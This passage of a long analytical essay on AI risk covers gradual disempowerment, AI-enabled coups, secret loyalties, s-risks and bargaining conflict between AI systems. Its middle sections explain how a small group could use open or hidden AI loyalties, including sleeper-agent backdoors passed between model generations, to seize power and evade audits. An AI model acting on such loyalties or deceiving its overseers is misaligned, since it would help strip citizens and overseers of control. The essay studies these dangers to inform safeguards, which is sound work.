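The best-known evidence about jobs comes from a 2025 study of American payroll records by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed work, while more experienced workers had not seen the same fall. Irwin and colleagues describe this as a 16 per cent rise in unemployment, but employment in an occupation can fall without unemployment rising by the same amount, because a young person who can't find work as a programmer may find it in a shop.

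This fits Drago and Laine's expectation that companies would replace junior staff first. It also fits the less dramatic explanation that companies are hiring fewer beginners while they wait to see what AI can do. Young workers in exposed occupations earn only a small part of national wages, so the gap could grow a lot before it much affected labour's 60 per cent share of GDP.

Even a large fall in wages would not settle the question. Between about 1790 and 1830, a period economists call Engels' Pause, real wages in Britain stagnated while output per worker rose quickly. Someone looking at the figures in 1820 might have concluded that machines had permanently cut workers out of the gains, but wages later recovered. Rising wages could mislead people too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early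 stages of automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. They could also check whether elections still change what governments do. Researchers could test the central claim about states well before full automation. It implies that if two countries have similar institutions but one gets much more of its revenue from AI, that country's government will gradually become less responsive to its citizens. If it stayed just as responsive, the comparison with oil states would look much weaker.

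## Concentration of power in a few people

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone planning it, but some people want to rule, and AI that can replace workers and soldiers would make that easier. AI-enabled power concentration means a small group using AI to gain vast, unchecked power over everyone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

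### Why alignment would not prevent it

Rulers, like anyone running a large project, depend on people who can refuse to help. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak.

Davidson explained how this limits coups in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most side with whoever seems to be winning. A small part of an army can therefore take over a country. For the same reason, coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution. A military government also needs everyone else's cooperation to run the country after a coup, and one in Ghana became so unpopular that it handed power back.

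AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Better alignment would not solve this problem, because an obedient AI will help a user who wants to rule. Alignment might even help a plotter, since a president who knew that military AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it control of an army. If he wrongly believed it was aligned, he might still stage a coup and then lose power to the AI.

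Forethought assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. The AI would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and control robots that could do a soldier's job. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each doing a month's or a year's thinking in a day. The British tests in 2026 showed that hacking ability has advanced quickly. Davidson expected strategic planning to take longer, because it is harder to give an AI quick feedback on a political plan than on a computer program.

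### Open loyalty to a leader

An AI workforce could have what Forethought calls singular loyalty, obeying one leader or a small group above everything else. This loyalty could be open. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so demanding robots that follow his orders might sound reasonable. Davidson thought a robot army with no other loyalty would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he wasn't confident the text would forbid it.

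Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. A robot that replaced a soldier would sometimes have to refuse an order, even if a general insisted that the order was legal. Commanders may not want to give a machine that much discretion, and in a war they might deploy the robots before anyone had worked out when they should refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first.

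Davidson thought a plotter could seize power with 10 per cent of military AI systems loyal to them, if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Simply telling these systems to stay out of politics may therefore not be safe.

Even without robots, loyal AI could also help a leader concentrate power. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI officials, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences and ignore the same offences by friends. He could remove the limits on his power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela, without sending troops into the capital.

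### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has been built with a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while seeming to work for its users. A head of state has little need for secret loyalties, because he can demand obedience openly. The head of an AI company has no authority over the army, so he would have to hide his control of the army's AI systems.

Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought judged that in 2025 it would be very difficult to do this to a widely used model without anyone noticing, because too many people would be involved in the work. If AI did the research instead, few people might be in a position to notice. One generation of AI could then pass a hidden loyalty on to the next, possibly several times before an army tested the finished product.

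Davidson saw serious obstacles to hiding a loyalty in an AI model. Somebody might invent a better test years later and find the loyalty in a stored copy, so a plotter could never be sure of escaping detection. Armies would probably use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of one model, and keeping hidden control of them all might be very hard. He therefore thought a company would face a much higher technical hurdle than a head of state.

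### Exclusive access

If everybody had equally good AI, people could use it to stop each other from seizing power. But Forethought expects access to narrow, because fewer companies will be able to afford to build the most advanced models, AI that improves AI could put the leading company further ahead, and governments might merge the remaining projects. Within each project, executives could demand unrestricted use of the best models while AI replaced most of their staff.

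Safety measures can have the same effect. For example, OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities made those abilities harder for criminals to use but also left fewer people with the best tools. However, AISI found that open-weight models were only months behind closed ones at hacking, which suggests that exclusive access doesn't last long at present. A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI research sped up sharply. This part of the argument therefore relies on something like the first two premises of the lone-superintelligence story, fast progress and a single project far ahead, while the concern about open loyalty to a president does not.

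Forethought's fictional example combines all three dangers. The US government puts all advanced AI development under one man, Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. Nobody else has AI good enough to check his work, so he can make every later system secretly loyal to him, including the army's. When the president threatens to start a war, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

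The story shows how one advantage could help a plotter gain another, but each step could also fail. Asked about the United States, Davidson gave a "very made up" 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup. He reasoned that some steps were likely and perhaps two had about a 40 per cent chance each, which together gives 16 per cent. He then suggested that the true figure might be higher because either a president or a company could try.

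### How it differs from misuse and gradual disempowerment

An AI-enabled coup would count as misuse under most definitions because the harm is deliberate. But most safeguards against misuse are designed for threats from customers or thieves. A coup leader may hold office lawfully, be authorized to use the AI, and break no law until the last step.

Concentration of power differs from gradual disempowerment in that some people win and can still have their orders obeyed. Under gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, even company owners and politicians may lose control of what their institutions do.

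In practice, the two can overlap. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers more than coups. A few people might also become so rich that they could ignore governments, or gain control over what everyone else believes. Governments that relied on AI revenue, like the oil states in the previous section, would have less reason to resist them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a version in which voters happily elect whoever offers them the most money, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

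One route to such wealth is to grow faster than everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns 1 per cent of world income and grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would earn as much as everyone else combined after about 20 years, and 99 per cent of world income after about 40. No company today earns even 1 per cent of world GDP, and to keep growing this fast the company would have to stop rivals from copying its AI for decades. The calculation shows why a lasting monopoly would matter so much, but not that one is likely.

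People who study these risks disagree about which matters most. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic of Kulveit and colleagues guessed that the dangers they described were a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Hadshar also found disagreement over whether to separate human takeover from AI takeover. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing her article, she recorded two complaints. One is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which kind was happening. Investigators might still settle the question by finding out who could switch the AI off. The other complaint is that it hardly matters who ends up in charge because most of the future's value is lost either way, which depends on how bad human rule would be.

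### Whether human takeover would be better

A coup in one country would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. Davidson worried most about the United States because it leads in AI, and a dictator there might be able to dominate the rest of the world. He thought the country was unlikely to dominate others while power inside it remained divided, since some Americans would object and competing companies would keep selling AI abroad cheaply.

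Such a regime could last because AI could weaken strikes and revolts and keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. 80,000 Hours gives the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group can do when nobody can stop it. Even a kind ruler might make his own moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans or Victorians would have done with the same power.

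There are also reasons for hope. AI could make ordinary people very rich, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents. A commenter under Hadshar's post argued that most people's selfish wants take few resources to satisfy, so someone who controlled whole galaxies would satisfy his own and use the rest for altruistic aims. This assumes that the ruler has altruistic aims and that those aims are good.

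Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compared the values of possible human and AI rulers. Developers reward AI for being honest and kind, and can watch it far more closely than anyone watches a person. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people. So he expected a typical AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical human.

But the comparison should be between an AI that has seized power and a human who has. If an AI has seized power, its developers' methods have at least partly failed, and its goals might be worthless to us. A person who does so is unlikely to be typical, and may be unusually ruthless or sadistic. Davidson thought AI would at least be less likely to want revenge. He also suggested that training might fail to make an AI obedient but still give it fairly good values.

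Davidson's strongest counterargument was that future models may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as programming, that reward success rather than kindness. An AI trained this way might use the future for something of almost no value to people. He still leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, though he called his essay a rough research note. One reader, replying under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, recalled that he and others had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

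If that reader is right, human takeover might even be desirable. A commenter made this argument under *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson's forum post about the report. Suppose AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and human takeover only 10 per cent of it. Human takeover might then be the best available outcome, because it could end the race that causes much of the danger from AI.

Suppose an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of it. If human takeover replaces the other outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, it raises the future's expected value whenever the chance of AI takeover, if no human takes over first, is above 10 per cent. Davidson's rough estimate of that chance was about 10 per cent, the break-even point. If human takeover destroyed half of the future's value, the chance would have to be above 50 per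 cent.

The table uses invented figures, with *p* at 20 per cent and human takeover at 10 per cent.

| Case | AI takeover | Human takeover | Neither | Average value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover is impossible | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| It replaces other outcomes in proportion | 18% | 10% | 72% | 81% |
| It happens only where AI would have been safe | 20% | 10% | 70% | 79% |
| Safeguards halve both risks in the second row | 9% | 5% | 86% | 90.5% |

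One reply is that the third row is more realistic than the second because a would-be ruler has to trust his AI. Daniel Filan, who hosted the AXRP interview, pointed out that an executive who can build an AI that deceives everybody else should worry that it is deceiving him too. Even a 5 per cent chance that it is might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was only partly convinced, since the executive might have much better tests than outsiders and might have been willing to deploy the AI anyway. But he agreed that a plotter would need to spread his AI faster than usual, and that fear of misalignment would make him hesitate.

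Coups are therefore more likely where AI is trustworthy or seems to be. A coup that uses trustworthy AI replaces a future that would probably have gone well. If the AI only seems trustworthy, it may later remove the ruler, in which case the coup has not prevented an AI takeover.

The two risks also share causes, since a single project far ahead of the rest, or an army made of robots, would help both a human plotter and a misaligned AI. This weakens the commenter's conclusion that there is little reason to work on preventing coups, though it doesn't refute the calculation, because a coup in a very dangerous world is more likely to replace an AI takeover. *AI-enabled coups* notes that many of the same safeguards work against both dangers, which is why the last row of the table looks so much better than the others.

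The argument also depends on a human takeover ending the race. A coup in Washington would not stop Chinese companies unless the United States were already far ahead, and 80,000 Hours warns that fear of losing everything might make the competitors more reckless before anyone takes over.

### Safeguards

Forethought's proposals fall into three groups: rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to spread power among more people. The table shows how they apply to the three dangers.

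| Danger | Who could most easily exploit it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A head of state | AI that puts the law first, and military command divided among many people |
| Secret loyalty | The head of an AI company | Independent audits, strong internal security, and AI from several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | Company executives or senior officials | Disclosure of new abilities, and wider access to them |

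Auditors would need to examine a model's training data and inner workings, because a disloyal system could pass ordinary tests. Security would have to hold even against a company's most senior staff. Davidson suggested that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both. Forethought also suggested a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens.

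A determined leader could remove some of these protections. Forethought hopes that many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy chance, and that safeguards could prevent such chances. It also points out that today's powerful people have good reason to support limits, since most of them would lose if a rival took over.

The safeguards could also backfire. Stronger government oversight would make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so, and publicity about the danger could prompt people to try. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders using the risk as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies. Another, under Hadshar's post, thought her list lacked the best remedy, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that dangerous concentrations of power might not require superintelligence,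 so the ban might have to come much earlier.

In 2026, researchers began to analyze the problem in more detail. One approach uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds to examine how AI would affect each. It also draws on research into how dictators protect themselves against coups. Some of the dictators' methods, such as requiring several people to approve an important order, could be used to protect a democracy instead.

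### Rules against helping with a power grab

Forethought wanted developers to put rules about coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how an AI should behave. OpenAI's charter already committed the company to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, but that was a promise about the company's conduct. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 restricts the model itself. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier or an official might refuse.

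Such a rule works only if the AI recognises what is happening. Plotting can look like ordinary lobbying, and defenders also search computer networks for weaknesses so they can repair them. An AI that sees one small task at a time may never see the plan. Forethought therefore recommends that companies keep records and review them for patterns across many conversations. The company that writes the rule can also change it, or train another version of the model without it. Forethought suggests putting similar rules into contracts with governments, so that neither side could change them alone.

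It is also hard to say what counts as illegitimate. Forethought's simplest answer is that AI should follow the law, but Filan worried that AI might follow it too faithfully. The American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and people in a dictatorship may have good reason to break the law too. Laws can also be unclear. Filan's example was whether the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy.

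Davidson accepted that even a careful version of the rule might preserve too much of the present order. He pointed out that automating an army means deciding, deliberately or not, whose side it will take if California tries to secede. One of his suggestions was that in a crisis AI should predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Without that condition, corrupt judges could authorise a coup, but it leaves the AI to decide whether the judges are corrupt.

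## Astronomical suffering and conflict between AI systems

An s-risk (short for "suffering risk") is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. One example is the risk that a cruel ruler who could never lose power would use AI to enforce his wishes on many planets. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, notes that sadism, psychopathy and narcissism tend to occur together, so people who want others to suffer may be unusually inclined to seek power.

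### What counts as an s-risk

Before the term "s-risk" was in use, Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, asked what would happen to suffering if humans or their machines settled space. He put the chance that settlement would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70 per cent, not counting happiness. For most of the ways settlers might reduce suffering, he could think of a way they might increase it at least as much. For example, they could rescue wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any, and settlers could certainly bring animals from Earth. Life on a planet also uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured more of it could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would probably grow unless very few of them suffered.

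In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", relative to the future suffering that people should expect and could affect. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) instead requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. Factory farming is not an s-risk by his test, although farmers now kill about 70 billion land animals a year. If the future were likely to be full of suffering anyway, an event a thousand times worse than factory farming could pass Baumann's test but fail Althaus and Gloor's.

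Althaus and Gloor illustrate the difference between an s-risk and an existential risk with an imagined future of 10³⁵ happy beings, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There would be only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so humanity would have fulfilled nearly all of its potential. But the unhappy beings would outnumber everyone alive today by more than a thousand trillion to one. The table compares this future with three others.

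| Future | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone, and no other civilisation replaces ours | Yes | Yes | No |
| People live comfortably for ever under machines that give them no say | No | Yes | No |
| 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones | No | No | Yes |
| A misaligned AI kills everyone and fills the galaxy with workers that suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

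In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks*, Max Daniel instead introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risk. That makes sense for someone who thinks suffering on this scale would ruin humanity's potential whatever else the future contained.

### How it could happen

Baumann sorts s-risks by what causes the suffering. An *incidental* s-risk is a side effect of people or machines pursuing some other goal. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so programs might also learn faster with something like it, and a large economy might run on huge numbers of such programs. An AI might simulate human minds to predict how people will behave, or a company might sell violent games with characters that can feel. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, in which most slaveholders wanted cheap labour and didn't care how much the slaves suffered.

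An *agential* s-risk comes from somebody who means to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge, or to carry out a threat. A *natural* s-risk involves no powerful agent. For example, animals on many planets might suffer from hunger, disease and predators, as they do on Earth. If humans had spread those animals by making other planets habitable, the s-risk would be incidental. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has found life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering.

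Baumann offers all these examples as informed guesses and warns that together they might cover only a small fraction of what could go wrong. In his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*, he describes the types of s-risk and then discusses whether anyone should focus on them.

### The case for giving s-risks priority

The case for prioritizing s-risks begins with their scale. The future may contain far more minds than the present, many of them digital, so even if only a small proportion had miserable lives, their number would be enormous. But philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could suffer. If it couldn't, most of the scenarios above would involve no suffering, except that of any animals settlers might spread.

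Predicting what an action today will do in a million years is also very hard. DiGiovanni answers that some changes may last indefinitely once they happen. The first AI that could defeat its rivals and protect its goals from change might permanently set the direction of the future, so people could affect the far future just by influencing that AI's goals. They would then need to forecast over a much shorter period, but they would still have to work out which goals would lead to more suffering.

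Althaus and Gloor argue that s-risks are fairly likely because they could happen in many ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will occur. Ten independent scenarios with a 1 per cent chance each would give a total of about 9.6 per cent. The conclusion depends on the probability of each scenario. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be about one in 100,000. The scenarios are also not independent, since most require both settlement of space and powerful agents that don't care about suffering. DiGiovanni, who favours work on s-risks, accepts that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction.

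Few people work on s-risks, so the first efforts might achieve a lot. Althaus and Gloor thought this was partly because people avoid thinking about horrible futures, and because preventing extinction also appeals to their wish to save themselves and their families. In 2016 the Center on Long-Term Risk was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks. 80,000 Hours now lists a second, the Center for Reducing Suffering. But people who have never heard of s-risks may still be reducing them, for example by making politics less polarised. Others may have considered s-risks and decided they are too unlikely to work on.

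Althaus and Gloor think it is easier to avoid the worst outcomes than to create a utopia, which they compare to hitting a bull's-eye. DiGiovanni similarly suggests that preventing s-risks from AI might require solving only parts of the problem of controlling AI. That would be a reason to work on those parts only if others weren't going to solve them anyway. Avoiding the worst outcomes also depends on recognising what could lead to them, which is difficult if, as Baumann expects, most of the possible causes are unknown.

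The last part of the case is moral. Althaus and Gloor use an exchange rate, which is how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. If the future will probably contain three times as much happiness as suffering, someone who weighs the two equally should be pleased that humanity survives, but someone who weighs suffering five times as heavily should not. Some prominent effective altruists had privately guessed that the ratio of happiness to suffering would be a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor thought far too high. On some views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so the ratio doesn't matter.

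DiGiovanni adds that a person who is unsure which moral view is right still has a reason to prevent severe suffering, because it is bad according to nearly every view, while views differ about what is good. MacAskill thinks the same uncertainty means we should keep humanity alive so that our descendants can work out what matters. Tomasik doubted that they would act on the answer, since many people today know that farm animals suffer and eat them anyway.

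These disagreements affect practical decisions because measures that reduce one risk may increase another, as Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. A shelter that saves humanity from a plague also preserves the chance that humanity will do something terrible later. Tomasik nevertheless thought that people worried about suffering should not try to stop space settlement, because they would probably lose and could achieve more by offering their support in exchange for safeguards, such as rules against simulations that suffer.

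### Why attention turned to conflict

Threats could cause astronomical suffering even if nobody wanted it. An AI that only wants resources may threaten to do whatever its opponent would hate most. If the opponent cares about other beings, the worst threat may be to make a great many of them suffer. This threat would therefore work better against an AI that cared more about others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk made such conflicts its main technical subject. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) gave several reasons for this focus. More powerful parties can destroy more when they fail to agree. AI may also change how agents bargain, because a program might be able to prove what it will do, rewrite its own goals, or predict its opponent by simulating it. The problem doesn't depend on one particular kind of AI, since people with powerful but narrow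 tools could have the same conflicts.

DiGiovanni thought that work on cooperation between AI systems was neglected even compared with alignment. Research on cooperation also suits people who doubt that they can predict the far future, because game theorists and political scientists have studied bargaining for decades. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which was inspired by GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, works on many of the same questions, though its interest in cooperation goes well beyond astronomical suffering.

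### Why capable AI systems might still fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually be better off agreeing to the war's eventual settlement without fighting. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why this would not be obvious to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with at least broadly human abilities. His answer builds on a 1995 article in which the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rational states fight.

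One cause of conflict is private information. Suppose A and B both want territory worth 100, and A doesn't know whether B is strong. If A demands everything, a weak B will give in and A will get 100, but a strong B will fight, which leaves A with −50 and B with 20. If A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak, the demand is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 to A on average. An even split would give A only 50, so A makes the demand. One time in five this leads to a war that leaves both sides worse off than an even split. A strong B can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

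Another cause of conflict is that the parties may be unable to commit themselves. If B is growing stronger, A may attack now because it can't trust B to stay generous later. The same problem arises when the parties dispute something they can't divide, such as a holy site. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes a solution to that problem, adapted from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose the site is worth 100 to each side, A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B. Letting a trusted simulator pick the winner with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. But the side that loses the draw will want to fight unless something binds both sides to the result.

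AGIs might deal with these two causes better than governments do. They could let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why this might not be enough. Early AGIs might be able to start a war before they could do either of these things. Making themselves easier to inspect might take time that they couldn't spare in a race. And some minds may be so complicated that nobody could find out how willing they are to fight without running enormous simulations. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory of war to humans and AI. It finds both causes especially likely in a conflict between them, partly because people can't easily measure what an AI can do or see how it works.

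Better ways to make commitments would not solve a third problem, in which each side commits before it knows what the other has done. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In his version, a driver who stays on course wins 1 if the other swerves, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. Staying on course is the better choice for a driver who thinks the other is more than 90 per cent likely to swerve. A driver can make that more likely by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

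AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might rush to make threats they can't withdraw, which Clifton calls a commitment race. More transparency lets each side notice a dangerous commitment in time, but it also gives them more reason to make commitments. To reduce the danger, agents could promise to punish the other side only for rejecting a fair division. This works if both sides calculate fairness in the same way, but may fail if their formulas differ slightly. Clifton suggests settling such clashes with further rounds of bargaining.

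All this assumes that conflict harms both sides. A spiteful AI, which wants its opponent to lose, gains something from the damage. Clifton thinks an AI that cares only about this is unlikely, but training could produce milder spite. If developers keep the agents that do best compared with the others, an agent can succeed by hurting its rivals as well as by improving.

### Redirecting a threat

Clifton's 2020 agenda includes a game in which a Threatener demands resources from a Target. The table shows their payoffs for each outcome, with the Target's first. The original game has only the first and last columns.

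| | Threatens what the Target cares about | Threatens a surrogate goal | Makes no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

In the original game, the Threatener should make the threat only if it expects the Target to give in with a probability above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The dangerous outcome is at the bottom left, where the Threatener has misjudged the Target and carries out the threat. Both sides then do worse than if there had been no threat.

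A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the new goal to a honeypot. In one of Clifton's examples, developers design an AI to respond to a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat against its owner's deepest values. The AI gives in just as often as before, but if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener only simulates some clouds.

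In the middle column, the AI acts as if the bottom outcome were worth −10, but to its owner it is worth 0. After a refusal, the Threatener loses 1.9 if it threatened the surrogate goal and 2 if it threatened the real one, so it has no reason to threaten the real goal. If the Target gives in half the time, the Target gets −7.5 on average in the original game and the Threatener gets 1.5. With the surrogate goal, they get −2.5 and 1.55.

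Oesterheld later worked with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer on a more general version, which they called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the original game would have gone, so nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome was. In Clifton's game, both sides get the same payoffs as before if a threat succeeds or no threat is made, and both are hurt less if a threat fails. The Target can therefore adopt the surrogate goal without knowing whether the Threatener is bluffing.

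This conclusion requires the two sides to play the new game as they would have played the old one. Clifton's numbers don't quite guarantee that. The Threatener loses less when a threat fails, so a threat is worth making at a 27.5 per cent chance of success instead of 29 per cent. The difference is small, but a surrogate that reduced the loss much further would encourage many more threats.

### When the other side would refuse

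A Threatener has no reason to accept the surrogate if it expects to gain less. The Target's owner has a strong incentive to cheat by telling the AI to give in to real threats but ignore threats about clouds. A Threatener who suspected this would threaten something real. So the AI must give in equally often to both kinds of threat, and the Threatener must be able to check that it will. Clifton points out that outsiders are unlikely to be able to read the goals of advanced AI systems. He suggests cryptographic proofs that would reveal the surrogate goal without revealing how the AI would answer a particular threat.

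Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a Threatener who knows better than the Target how much reputation it would lose, or how third parties would react, if it carried out either threat. If other countries would punish an attack on people but not a burst of cloud simulations, the Threatener would lose much less by carrying out the surrogate threat, so the surrogate invites more threats. If the simulations would use a lot of expensive computing, the Threatener may prefer to attack people. The Target has to choose a surrogate that would make the Threatener lose nearly as much as the original threat would, without knowing either amount. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann treats this as one of two key obstacles to using the idea.

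Even slight spite can ruin the arrangement. If the Threatener gets 0.2 points of enjoyment from real harm, it loses 1.8 points by carrying out the real threat, less than the 1.9 it would lose by carrying out the surrogate one. Surrogate goals therefore offer little protection against agential s-risks that come from sadists or vengeful rulers.

Clifton also worries that the reason for adopting a surrogate goal might apply again to the surrogate itself. A Target might adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, and then a third to protect the second. If each has to be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, the Target could end up giving away much more than it would have with a single surrogate.

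In April 2026, researchers published experiments on whether language models can use a surrogate goal. They tried to make a language-model agent react to threats to burn money as it reacted to ordinary threats. They compared four methods, which used prompts, further training (fine-tuning) or "scaffolding", extra software around the model that structures how it handles a task. Fine-tuning and scaffolding produced the intended behaviour more precisely than simple prompts. Scaffolding did best overall when the researchers also considered side effects on the agent's abilities and on its behaviour in other situations.

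The result suggests that a developer can bring an agent closer to the requirement of giving in equally often to both kinds of threat than a written instruction would. But the experiments tested only the agent that receives threats, not the harder question of whether a suspicious opponent would believe in the surrogate and target it. Scaffolding may make the opponent harder to convince, since an owner who can add software around a model can also remove it before the threat arrives.

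*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broader recent paper that Hammond and others wrote partly at the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats conflict as one of three main ways that groups of AI systems can fail, and lists commitment problems and unequal information among its causes. The lack of concessions in Payne's simulated nuclear crises also gives developers reason not to assume that language models will seek a settlement.

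### What alignment would fix

The obvious way to prevent s-risks from AI is to align it with people who dislike suffering, but according to the near-miss argument, an attempt that almost works might be worse than one that fails completely. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to cause suffering for its own sake, but an AI that had learned to value minds, and whose values contained one important mistake, might fill the universe with minds in terrible states.

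DiGiovanni gives a small example from OpenAI. Researchers there meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly. The training taught the model what people disliked, but a bug made it use that knowledge to produce as much badly rated text as it could.

Whether this makes alignment work harmful depends on how the work changes the probability of each outcome and how much suffering each would contain. Suppose extra work makes complete failure 10 percentage points less likely, full success 9 points more likely and a near miss 1 point more likely. If success involves no suffering, the work increases expected suffering only if a near miss would contain more than ten times as much as a complete failure. A complete failure might also contain a lot of suffering. Tomasik expected even a paperclip maximiser to run experiments on sentient creatures and build workers that might suffer.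 Careful developers would also look for reversed goals before releasing a powerful AI, although Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that tests would always find them.

A surrogate goal might also help if an AI's goals were reversed by mistake. If the thing the AI had hated most was a harmless object, it would now put its resources into making that object. Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's history of the idea. Making the object would have to take fewer resources than any other way of satisfying the reversed goal, or the AI might still cause suffering.

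Alignment also leaves human conflicts in place, so two hostile governments with perfectly obedient AIs could still misjudge each other or make threats too early. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when separate technical work on conflict would be useful. One objection to such work is that a capable and loyal AI would warn its owner against rash commitments, much as Shulman expected honest advisers to warn governments about a race.

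That warning might come too late if the owner had already made a threat that nobody could withdraw. People also bargain badly out of pride or anger, and an AI that learned from them might copy those habits instead of correcting them. Clifton therefore suggests writing a manual for the people who oversee early aligned AI, on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or forbid. He thinks the manual only has to keep people from locking in a catastrophic threat before their AI can help them think about it, which doesn't require solving bargaining theory.

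## Cases that fit several categories

If two governments' AI systems made threats that neither could withdraw, and a war followed, the war would be a structural risk, a multipolar failure and perhaps an s-risk. The definitions are sound, but their overlap matters to anyone trying to prevent such a war or estimate its probability. Three invented cases and one real case show what each label changes in practice. The useful questions are who intended what, whether changing one agent would have prevented the harm, who ends up with power, and whether the harm is sudden or slow.

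### An executive deceived by his AI

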